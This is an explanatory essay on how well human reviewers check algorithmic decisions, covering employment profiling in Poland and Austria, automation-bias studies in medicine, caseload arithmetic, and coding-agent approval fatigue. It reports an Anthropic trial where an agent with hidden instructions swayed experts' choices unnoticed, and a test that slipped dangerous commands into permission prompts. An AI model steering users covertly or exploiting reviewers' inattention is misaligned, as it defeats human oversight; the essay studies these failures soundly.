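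In 2015 the ministry moved the boundaries between the profiles, aiming for a split of 15%, 70% and 15%. It had estimated that this would change the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. If each of those people had one right profile, the old and new boundaries could not both have been right about them, so one set or the other must have misclassified at least 5% of clients. If that was the old set, the overrides of 2014 corrected at most 12% of its errors. This assumes that a right profile existed, which is doubtful because the ministry tuned the formula to produce groups of a chosen size, but the ministry needed the same assumption to justify restricting people's help.

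A third of the offices recorded no overrides. Whatever the formula's error rate, reviewers in those offices corrected none of its mistakes by overriding it.

The override rate limits how many errors reviewers could have corrected, but it doesn't show how many they did correct. If reviewers override 15% of cases and the algorithm is wrong in 15%, they may have corrected every error or changed only answers that were already right.

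### What the count leaves out

Reviewers may rarely overrule a tool because it is accurate. With a predictive model, an agency can test this explanation by comparing forecasts with later events, at least for clients whose treatment did not depend on the forecast. The Polish ministry could not do this because its formula made no forecast. Its only evidence was that counsellors rarely objected, and it had already noticed that they were reluctant to do so.

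Rules can also keep the override rate low. Staff who obey an instruction like the Swedish one, to primarily follow the recommendation, will rarely override it whether they agree or not. In Poland, staff could sometimes change the help a client got without an override. The law let offices give profile I clients support meant for profile II in justified cases, and one manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that staff should do this for motivated clients because it improved the office's results. The client's profile stayed the same, so no override appeared in the data.

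Counsellors' influence over the answers is a bigger problem for interpreting the rate. One question asked what made it hard for the client to take up work, and its list of more than 20 options did not include homelessness or a criminal record. A counsellor who interviewed a homeless client might tick "too much competition", reasoning that employers reject people without an address, or "lack of job search skills" if the problem seemed to be hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health. One approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III, whatever the automatic score.

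Such situations were common. In the 2019 survey by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, 61% of counsellors said that in at least half of their interviews they met an answer or situation that the list did not cover, and 82% reworded questions at least that often. Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers. If a client would commute for three hours a day but only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as readiness to commute, and the decision affected the score.

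Some of this was an honest attempt to fit a complicated life into a short list. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that counsellors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, and that this helps explain why they overrode it so seldom. Suppose a counsellor thinks a client belongs in profile II, interprets two doubtful answers so that the software proposes it, and then accepts the proposal. The ministry's statistics count this as agreement with the software, although the counsellor has in effect decided the case. The counsellor has also avoided the green warning and the written justification.

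This may be why the 2019 survey is hard to reconcile with the override rate. Most counsellors said that they usually or always corrected a profile that seemed wrong, yet the known share of corrected profiles was below 4%. They may have exaggerated their diligence, or few profiles may have seemed wrong because the counsellors had already adjusted the answers. Complaints from offices don't show which explanation is right. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports on a 2016 ministry survey in which 45% of the 327 responding offices said that profiling did not help them direct support better. But 88% objected to the list of services attached to each profile, so much of the discontent was about what a profile allowed, and an office could object to that while thinking that most clients had the right profile.

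Clients also adjusted their answers. According to Flaszyńska, the questionnaire eventually circulated online, and some people prepared answers that would put them in profile III so that the office would lose interest in them. Many had registered mainly for the free health insurance that came with unemployed status. If the counsellor went along with this, the profile suited both, and neither had a reason to question it.

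The Polish studies show that workarounds happened, but not how often. Counsellors may have shaped many more profiles than they overrode, or most of them may have clicked through the questions in four minutes and accepted the result. To find out, researchers could have had a second counsellor interview a sample of the same clients and compared the ticked answers. The differences would have shown how much the profile depended on the counsellor, but not whether that influence was good for clients. An adjusted answer can keep a homeless man out of profile III or put him in it, and unlike an override, it leaves no written reason for anyone to check.

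## Does seeing the algorithm's answer change the reviewer's own judgement?

The override counts from Poland and Spain include only cases in which the reviewer still disagreed with the algorithm at the end. If seeing the output persuades a caseworker to agree with it, the case is not counted, and the caseworker may sincerely report having decided independently. The question here is how often the decision a reviewer makes after seeing the output, $D(1)$, differs from the one the same reviewer would have made without it, $D(0)$.

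Researchers have studied this effect mostly in doctors, by changing when they see the algorithm's answer or by planting wrong answers. Reviewers who see the answer before forming a view tend to move towards it, whether it is right or wrong. Results are less consistent for reviewers who have already committed to their own answer. In one experiment they ignored nearly all of the software's output, while in two others they gave up their own answer more than half the time.

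### How an early output shapes a judgement

Anchoring is the best-known effect. Suppose a caseworker would have put a client's chance of finding work at 60%, but sees the system's 36% first and settles on 45%. The caseworker now thinks the client's prospects are fairly poor, so the system's category seems reasonable. Professional experience does not necessarily prevent this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they anchored on the prices as heavily as the students did. The agents also largely denied that the price had influenced them, while the students admitted it.

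Seeing the algorithm's output early also affects where reviewers look. A caseworker who opens a file marked "far from the labour market" may ask about health and debts, and never learn that a former employer has promised the person a job in the spring. Software that marks suspicious spots on scans can have a similar effect. When 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without such software, the six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it, according to The Transmitter. They may have searched the unmarked areas less thoroughly, though the result alone cannot establish that.

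Many systems also give reasons for their answers. Austria's system supplied a short explanatory text, which an adviser could have repeated to the client without weighing it. A plausible reason makes an answer easier to accept, and the reviewer can write it in the file, where it will look like independent reasoning.

Any of these effects can lead a reviewer to repeat the system's answer instead of giving an independent second opinion, because the reviewer starts from the system's number, its choice of evidence or its argument.

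### Who reads the scan first?

Medical imaging is the best place to test this, because the point at which radiologists see the software's results has long been an explicit choice. In 1998, US regulators approved the first commercial software for marking mammograms as a second reader, for use after the radiologist's own reading. Later products could show their results during the reading, which saves a step but leaves the radiologist with no unaided opinion to compare with the software's.

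In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared two ways of showing AI results to 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw these results from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results and could then revise it.

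When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, against 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% line, where the AI's confidence was almost the same but it flagged only those above the line. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Some of that rise must reflect the X-rays themselves, because the share also rose from 25% to 40% among those who answered first, but the rise was nearly twice as large among those who saw the flag from the start.

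Seeing the AI's answer early made radiologists more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On findings where experts seldom disagree, those who saw it from the start were 96% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 91% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start and 90% for those who answered first. The order made little difference to accuracy on critical findings, which need immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully whatever the AI had flagged.

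The eight who answered first made surprisingly little use of the AI. They revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that differed from its own, even though it was more accurate than they were, at 94% against 90%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how often it was right when they disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two conflicting answers is correct, and their final diagnoses differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. If $x$ is the share of all findings on which only the AI was right, and $y$ the share on which only the radiologist was right, then

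$$x + y = 11\%, \qquad x - y = 94\% - 90\% = 4\%.$$

This gives $x = 7.5\%$ and $y = 3.5\%$, so the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements they let stand, where "right" means agreeing with at least half of the 10 to 13 expert radiologists who had labelled each image. Answering first protected this group from some of the AI's mistakes, but largely because they ignored the AI.

The order also affected when radiologists wanted a colleague's opinion. Those who had the AI's results from the start wanted a colleague to check 22% of the time when they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, compared with 9% for those who answered before seeing the results. They seem to have taken a disagreement with the AI more seriously. When they agreed with the AI on a flagged finding, they asked for a colleague less often than the other group did.

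The study had only 19 participants and used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, so these gaps are suggestive at best. The radiologists also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. Earlier experiments with members of the public, which Fogliato and colleagues review, had mixed results. One detected no anchoring, another found slightly better predictions when people answered first, and a third found that people who answered first followed fewer wrong suggestions.

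### What happens when the suggestion is wrong?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

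Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the two figures doesn't isolate the harm from wrong suggestions, since right suggestions may have raised accuracy.

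*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' judgements of 20 brain artery scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI raised a false alarm about an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false alarm. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

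Experience helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. In the earlier mammogram study, the readers whom the software made worse at finding difficult cancers were the most skilled ones. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that senior staff will resist a bad suggestion.

Doctors in a working clinic may also be less suggestible than volunteers in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, checked whether doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classification program could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the chatbot never swayed anyone, because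 individual decisions could have changed without leaving a pattern across the notes.

### When the output comes with an argument

The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the algorithm's result were then shown a flag and a confidence score, but no reasons. A language model can explain its answer and cite sources, which seems to make the answer much harder to ignore.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors saw a language model's answer, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, only after giving their own. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer, then kept or changed theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

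In 219 cases, either the doctor or the model was right, but not both. Doctors gave up their initial answer in 127 of these cases (58%). They abandoned 64% of their wrong answers and 35% of their right ones, so they were not simply deferring to the model. The model's citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When the model was wrong, doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of its sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

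Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how supportive the citations appeared, so reverse causation may explain part of this difference. A doctor already persuaded by the model may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. However, a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues points in a similar direction. As *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises it, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

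Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the doctor may matter less when it also gives an argument. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The summary may have narrowed the gap between the two orders, because it showed clinicians the disagreements either way.

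### The coin-flip trial

In all these studies, researchers could say which answer was right. But many professional decisions have several defensible answers, and people choose between them based on their experience and values. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial about such decisions. Its summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

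In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

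The analysts faced four choices, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. Each choice had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, none of the analysts suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance.

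On the four analytical choices, they went with the agent's side 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. The coin flips settled a large part of the analysis. Suppose the analysts followed the agent, whichever side it took, on a share $d$ of the choices and ignored it on the rest. They would still match its side by luck on half of the rest, so

$$d + \frac{1 - d}{2} = 0.86,$$

which gives $d = 0.72$. The trial's main estimate is the same: changing the agent's side shifted the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points.

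KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one on 77% of the choices. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. That was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed, so hardly any of those analysts would have switched if the agent hadn't disagreed.

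Afterwards the analysts recalled most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They were not necessarily hiding anything, because someone convinced by an argument does hold the view it supports, and people asked why they chose a method tend to talk about the method. But an auditor reading those answers would have found sensible professional reasons and little sign that coin flips had decided most of the analysis.

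Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. An analyst with no strong preference could reasonably take the one the agent had already argued for. The 86% therefore measures the agent's influence, not how often analysts would have accepted a bad method. The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

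Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending or ending the service when the agent favoured that option, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent may have had more influence through the earlier steps. The sides it was assigned on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it carries less weight than the registered ones.

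The trial has other limitations. It used one task and synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had no more than two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take a side, which ordinary users seldom do. But an agent without that instruction still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so it was hardly neutral. If many organisations use the same agent, their analysts may reach the same conclusions for reasons they would not think to report.

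### Why reviewers sometimes ignore good advice

Research on algorithm aversion might seem to contradict this. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015, after their experiments found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm once they had watched it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes aversion as the opposite of automation bias.

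Doctors have had good advice available without making full use of it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians may have distrusted the model, but they also had to decide what to ask it, and may never have seen the answers it gave when researchers tested it alone.

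The same reviewer can neglect correct advice and defer to wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists kept 36% of their wrong answers when the model was right and gave up 35% of their right answers when it was wrong. A comparison of three experiments suggests that whether people had already answered also does not explain why they sometimes defer to the algorithm and sometimes neglect it.

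| Experiment | What reviewers saw after committing themselves | How often they gave up their own answer when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | A flag and a confidence score | 5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | An answer with cited sources | 58% of cases in which only one of the two was right |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | An agent's argument for the other option | 60% |

The most obvious difference is that the dermatologists and analysts got reasons, while the veterinary radiologists got a number. Fogliato and colleagues suggest another explanation, that reopening a finished diagnosis is tiresome. Their radiologists would have had to go back over findings they had just settled, whereas the dermatologists had one question to answer and the analysts were still working. The tasks differ in too many ways to separate these explanations using the table.

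*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people rely more on an algorithm when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong outputs more often. Jana Lasser, a researcher at the University of Graz, suggests in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (2026) that people are also easier to sway on tasks they care less about, and describes Anthropic's task as fairly low-stakes. The veterinary results fit this idea, since anchoring was weakest for the findings that mattered most to the animal.

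Early experience with a system probably affects trust as well. Dratsch and colleagues first showed their readers ten correct suggestions, and the readers went on to follow many wrong ones. The people in the original aversion experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

An employment adviser using the planned Austrian system would have had reasons to defer to its score. The score would usually have been on file before the first appointment, when the adviser had not yet formed an opinion of the client, and the adviser could not have checked the forecast for months. But advisers hear how individual clients fared long before anyone compiles the statistics, and one who remembers a client whom the system misjudged badly might begin to dismiss its scores, including the accurate ones.

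## What do large caseloads and short appointments do to human review?

An adviser who distrusts a score still needs time to check it. When time is short, the adviser can't examine every case properly. The adviser also has more reason to accept a score, because overruling it takes time from the next client. The first problem follows directly from the number of clients and the time available. It is harder to establish how much the second changes what reviewers do, since the best field experiment on caseloads involved no algorithm and laboratory results are mixed.

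### How many cases can one person review?

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on human review as an inequality:

$$V \times L \leq C$$

Here $V$ is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, $L$ is the time one proper review takes, and $C$ is the time reviewers have. If $V \times L$ is greater than $C$, reviewers either skip some outputs or review each one less thoroughly.

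Suppose a job-centre adviser has 300 minutes for appointments and 30 clients to see in a day, each with a category proposed by an algorithm. That leaves ten minutes per client. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the adviser can do at most 15, and only by giving the other 15 clients no time at all. If the adviser spends one minute confirming each of the remaining categories, the number of full reviews $x$ has to satisfy

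$$20x + (30 - x) \leq 300,$$

which allows 14. With 40 clients the adviser could still do 13 full reviews, but the share of clients who get one would fall from 47% to about 33%.

The ten-minute average would be the same if the adviser rushed through all 30 cases. Fourteen full reviews may catch more mistakes than 30 hurried ones, provided the adviser can guess which cases are doubtful.

Overload also makes errors harder for managers to notice. In Naito's model, if a share $p$ of $V$ outputs is wrong and reviewers detect a share $d$ of those errors, they catch $Vpd$ errors and miss $Vp(1-d)$. Suppose six of the 30 categories are wrong. An adviser with enough time might detect 80% of the errors, or about five, while a rushed adviser might detect 40%, or two or three. With the rushed adviser, the office would record about half as many corrections, and a manager could easily conclude that the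 algorithm had improved.

Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The uncertain term is $L$, because a proper review may take two minutes for a simple case and an hour for a complicated one. But an office has to estimate $L$ before it can know whether it has enough staff to review the algorithm's output.

### When overruling takes longer than accepting

Suppose now that confirming a category takes one minute and overruling it takes ten, because the adviser has to write down reasons and explain the change. The adviser thinks the category is wrong with probability $q$. Correcting a wrong category has a benefit $B$, changing a right one does harm $H$, overruling takes $t$ extra minutes, and each of those minutes would be worth $\lambda$ if the adviser spent it on other clients. Overruling is worthwhile if

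$$qB - (1-q)H > \lambda t,$$

so the adviser needs to be at least this sure that the category is wrong:

$$q^* = \frac{H + \lambda t}{B + H}.$$

Suppose the benefit of overruling a wrong category ($B$) and the harm of overruling a right one ($H$) are each worth 60 minutes of ordinary counselling. If overruling took no extra time, the adviser should do it whenever the category was more likely wrong than right. If it takes nine extra minutes at their ordinary value, the adviser should overrule only when the category is more than 57.5% likely to be wrong. When the waiting room is full and a minute is worth three times as much, this threshold rises to 72.5%. At seven times the ordinary value it passes 100%, and the adviser would do better to confirm even a category that is certainly wrong.

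Given the queue, confirming the algorithm's category may be the best use of this adviser's time, even though it harms a client whose category is wrong. The adviser confirms because of the workload, not out of laziness or too much trust in the algorithm. The same reasoning may partly explain why some Polish counsellors didn't change profiles they thought were wrong, although the warning message and fear of supervisors may have mattered more.

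Hurried reviewers tend to choose whichever option is quicker, whether or not the algorithm recommends it. Dismissing a hospital medication alert is often quicker than acting on it, so a hurried doctor will tend to overrule the software more. A hurried caseworker will tend to overrule an algorithm less, because accepting its recommendation is often quicker.

### How much time do Austrian advisers have?

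Opponents of the Austrian algorithm said that appointments at the employment service, AMS, usually last only 15 minutes, and a figure of about ten minutes also circulates. Neither figure seems to come from a published time study. Caseloads are better documented. In 2015, an AMS adviser had about 250 clients in the "counselling zone", which serves people who have been out of work for at least six months or are hard to place for other reasons. Advisers for the newly unemployed had about 100 each.

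An adviser who has 300 minutes a day for clients and works 20 days a month has 6,000 minutes a month for them. With 250 clients, that is 24 minutes a month each for the appointment, reading the file, looking for vacancies and paperwork. With 100 clients, it would be an hour each.

*Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS)* (2017), a report by Austria's national audit office, the Rechnungshof, shows that the average number of registered unemployed people rose by 44% between 2011 and 2015, while the number of AMS posts rose by 7%. The number of unemployed people per post therefore rose from 51 to 68, counting posts that involve no contact with clients. The number of people who were unemployed at some point in the year grew by only 14%, so much of the increase came from people staying unemployed for longer. The number of long-term unemployed people rose by 80%, and these clients have the longest files to read.

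AMS responded with several projects to relieve its staff. One, called "customer segmentation", concentrated resources on the groups with the best chances of finding work. The Rechnungshof found that AMS had not calculated how much any of these projects would save. It also found that AMS had failed to carry through a plan to move clients to online services, which left its staff with more work instead of less.

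Advisers still felt short of time after the algorithm had stalled. In *Zwischen Fördern und Fordern*, Schönherr and Glaser report on a survey of 762 AMS advisers, completed in 2023. Only 9% thought their number of clients had been reasonable in 2020, and 15% in 2021. Those were pandemic years, but 49% said time pressure had increased since 2019, and two-thirds said the same of administrative work. These figures reflect advisers' impressions rather than measured time.

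The same study linked advisers' answers to their clients' records. Clients whose advisers took private circumstances into account were unemployed for 20 fewer days. These advisers may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the habit may not explain the gap. Still, private circumstances are largely missing from the data AMS gave its model, and an adviser usually has to ask about them.

Asking questions takes time, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *An algorithm for the unemployed?* concludes that the algorithm, which sorts jobseekers into groups, would make counselling more efficient only if advisers adopted its groupings mostly as a matter of routine.

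### What did lighter caseloads change?

In one of the few randomised experiments on caseloads, AMS tested what happens when advisers get more time. AMS says it temporarily added staff at two offices, in Linz and at Esteplatz in Vienna, and lowered the caseload for a randomly selected group of clients at each.

The Vienna office had two departments that did the same work. During 2015, one took only clients born in January, February or March, and the other took everyone else. Birth month should have little to do with job prospects, so the assignment was close to random. The first department's caseload fell from about 250 clients per adviser to 100. The second department's caseload rose because unemployment was growing. The experiment therefore compares a light caseload with one that was heavier than usual.

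Clients of the first department had about six contacts with their adviser during the year and received 4.7 job proposals, compared with 3.6 contacts and 2.1 proposals in the other department. They left unemployment 62 days sooner on average. The share who had left unemployment within a year of entering the experiment was 7.7 percentage points higher. Of that difference, 4.8 points were people who took a job and 3.0 were people who left the labour force.

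Lighter caseloads did not benefit everyone. Advisers with fewer clients also monitored them more closely, and those clients were 3.7 percentage points more likely to have their benefits suspended. Women and foreigners spent more time out of the labour force, with no significant gain in employment. Wages in the new jobs were no higher. WIFO (2017), an Austrian economic research institute that reported on the Linz experiment, notes that staffing determines how much time advisers have to monitor clients as well as support them.

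After staff and programme costs, the extra advisers improved the public finances by about €1,075 per client, through lower benefit payments and higher taxes and contributions. This assumes that the clients didn't take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, and the evaluation found no sign that they did.

The experiment measured the effects of more counselling time when AMS had no algorithmic score in use for advisers to overrule, so it doesn't show that lighter caseloads would make overrides more frequent or more accurate. Six conversations give an adviser more chances than three or four to hear about a job promised for the spring. But advisers also used the extra time to send out more than twice as many job proposals, which an adviser could do while accepting every category an algorithm assigned.

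A field experiment in Switzerland tested the effect of scores instead. Caseworkers who received statistical predictions about their clients did not significantly change what they did. No field study appears to have randomised caseloads and also measured overrides. The Esteplatz office would have been well suited to such a study, because AMS could have given both departments the same scores, compared how often each overruled them, and later checked which clients found work.

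### Do hurried reviewers defer more?

Laboratory researchers have varied workload and time pressure directly. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers ran a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engines for faults and sometimes missed them. When the volunteers also had to steer and manage fuel, and the system's reliability stayed constant, they overlooked many of the faults it had missed. They caught such faults very efficiently when monitoring the system was their only task, so the competing work seems to have mattered a great deal.

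In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues asked people to predict students' results with an AI suggestion on the screen, and varied the time allowed for each case. People with more time were more likely to depart from wrong suggestions.

Rieger and Manzey (2022) found less support for the idea that people rely more on automation when hurried. Their participants searched X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or nine seconds, with or without an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the search, time pressure worsened performance both with and without the aid. If people had relied more on the highly reliable aid under pressure, their performance should have fallen less than that of people working alone. When the advice came after the search, time pressure worsened performance only for those without the aid. Time pressure did not improve the combined performance of person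 and aid in either experiment.

These experiments mostly test how limited attention affects reviewers. They are less informative about how the work of overruling a score affects them, because laboratory participants can usually disagree as quickly as they agree and have no clients waiting. Someone who would overrule a score with one keypress might not if it took ten minutes and a written justification. The results may therefore understate the effect of time pressure in an office where disagreeing takes longer.

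US patent examiners provide evidence from real work, although they review applications rather than an algorithm's output. When they are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application because the office expects senior staff to work faster. According to Naito's summary of the research, they then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. More experience ought to have had the opposite effect. Promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work, but one would expect people with less time to search less.

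Examiners with fewer hours granted patents more often, which is also consistent with refusal taking more work. Under US law, an applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can give a reason to refuse it, so granting is the default and refusing takes a search and an argument.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the number of submissions keeps growing. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, a jump that the trade press linked to drafting with AI. Naito calculates how long extra capacity lasts if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year. With growth $g$ and no further hiring, doubling capacity delays the point of overload by

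$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, or 2.6 years at 30% growth. One month's surge doesn't establish that applications will keep growing at such a rate. Nor does the calculation carry over to employment offices, where caseloads follow the labour market and can fall again. It applies where anyone can submit as much as they like and AI makes each submission cheap.

### Approval in seconds

Some organisations have reportedly given reviewers so little time that they could hardly have looked at the case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that flagged claims when the treatment was not on the insurer's list of approved treatments for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to about 100 hours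 of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

A doctor can recognise some mismatches very quickly, so speed alone doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. But nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures didn't reflect individual medical assessments. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, that it sped up payment for common and inexpensive procedures, and that patients had already been treated when the review took place. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to go ahead.

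The other widely cited case concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which they said had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, on the reasoning that the armed groups had no women in their ranks and so any woman on the list was a mistake. If the account is accurate, this check would have passed any man the system had wrongly marked.

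The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. No public record of the checks shows which account is right. The Cigna figure is a more reliable measurement than the 20 seconds, because it came from company records covering hundreds of thousands of decisions, while the 20 seconds is one officer's recollection.

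### Approving what a coding agent does

The largest volume of human approvals may now come from software development. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run commands or change files on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that permission prompts in the company's agent, Claude Code, require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users approve 97% of the prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. The approvals were not necessarily careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

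To find out whether users were rubber-stamping commands, Anthropic tested how they would respond to a bad one. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also gave the commands to an automated classifier, a program that judges whether an action is risky, and it blocked 89% of them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier had allowed.

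The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Someone who approves every prompt immediately will get through more of them than someone who reads them, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the beginning. Randomly assigning when each tester saw the dangerous command would not fully solve this problem if only fast clickers reached the later prompts.

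The results also call for caution because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier or the testers stopped a harmless one. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default, a change it made for most individual and team accounts that month. Even so, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so developers could be much more careful and still miss most of them.

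Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for different kinds of work.

Many developers had already reduced the number of prompts they saw. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval statistics leave out much of what people did to control the result or give up control of it, as was also true of the Polish counsellors who adjusted a client's answers.

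The same users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous, since the developer may have wanted a different design. A plan comes once, at a natural break in the work, and the developer can ask for changes in one sentence, while a permission prompt interrupts a task the developer wants finished.

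Interviews suggest that developers do much of their checking before and after a coding agent works. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits on it beforehand, divided large tasks into small ones, agreed a plan, and reviewed the result. One read and approved every line of code. Others treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done good work, relied on the code passing its tests, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When they didn't know the programming language or library, some just trusted the agent.

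These shortcuts are sensible ways to fit $V \times L$ into the working day, but they can miss faults because an agent can depart from its plan and tests catch only what someone thought to test for. The interviewees were experienced, and 12 of them worked at one large technology company, so developers with less experience or fewer resources may review less well.

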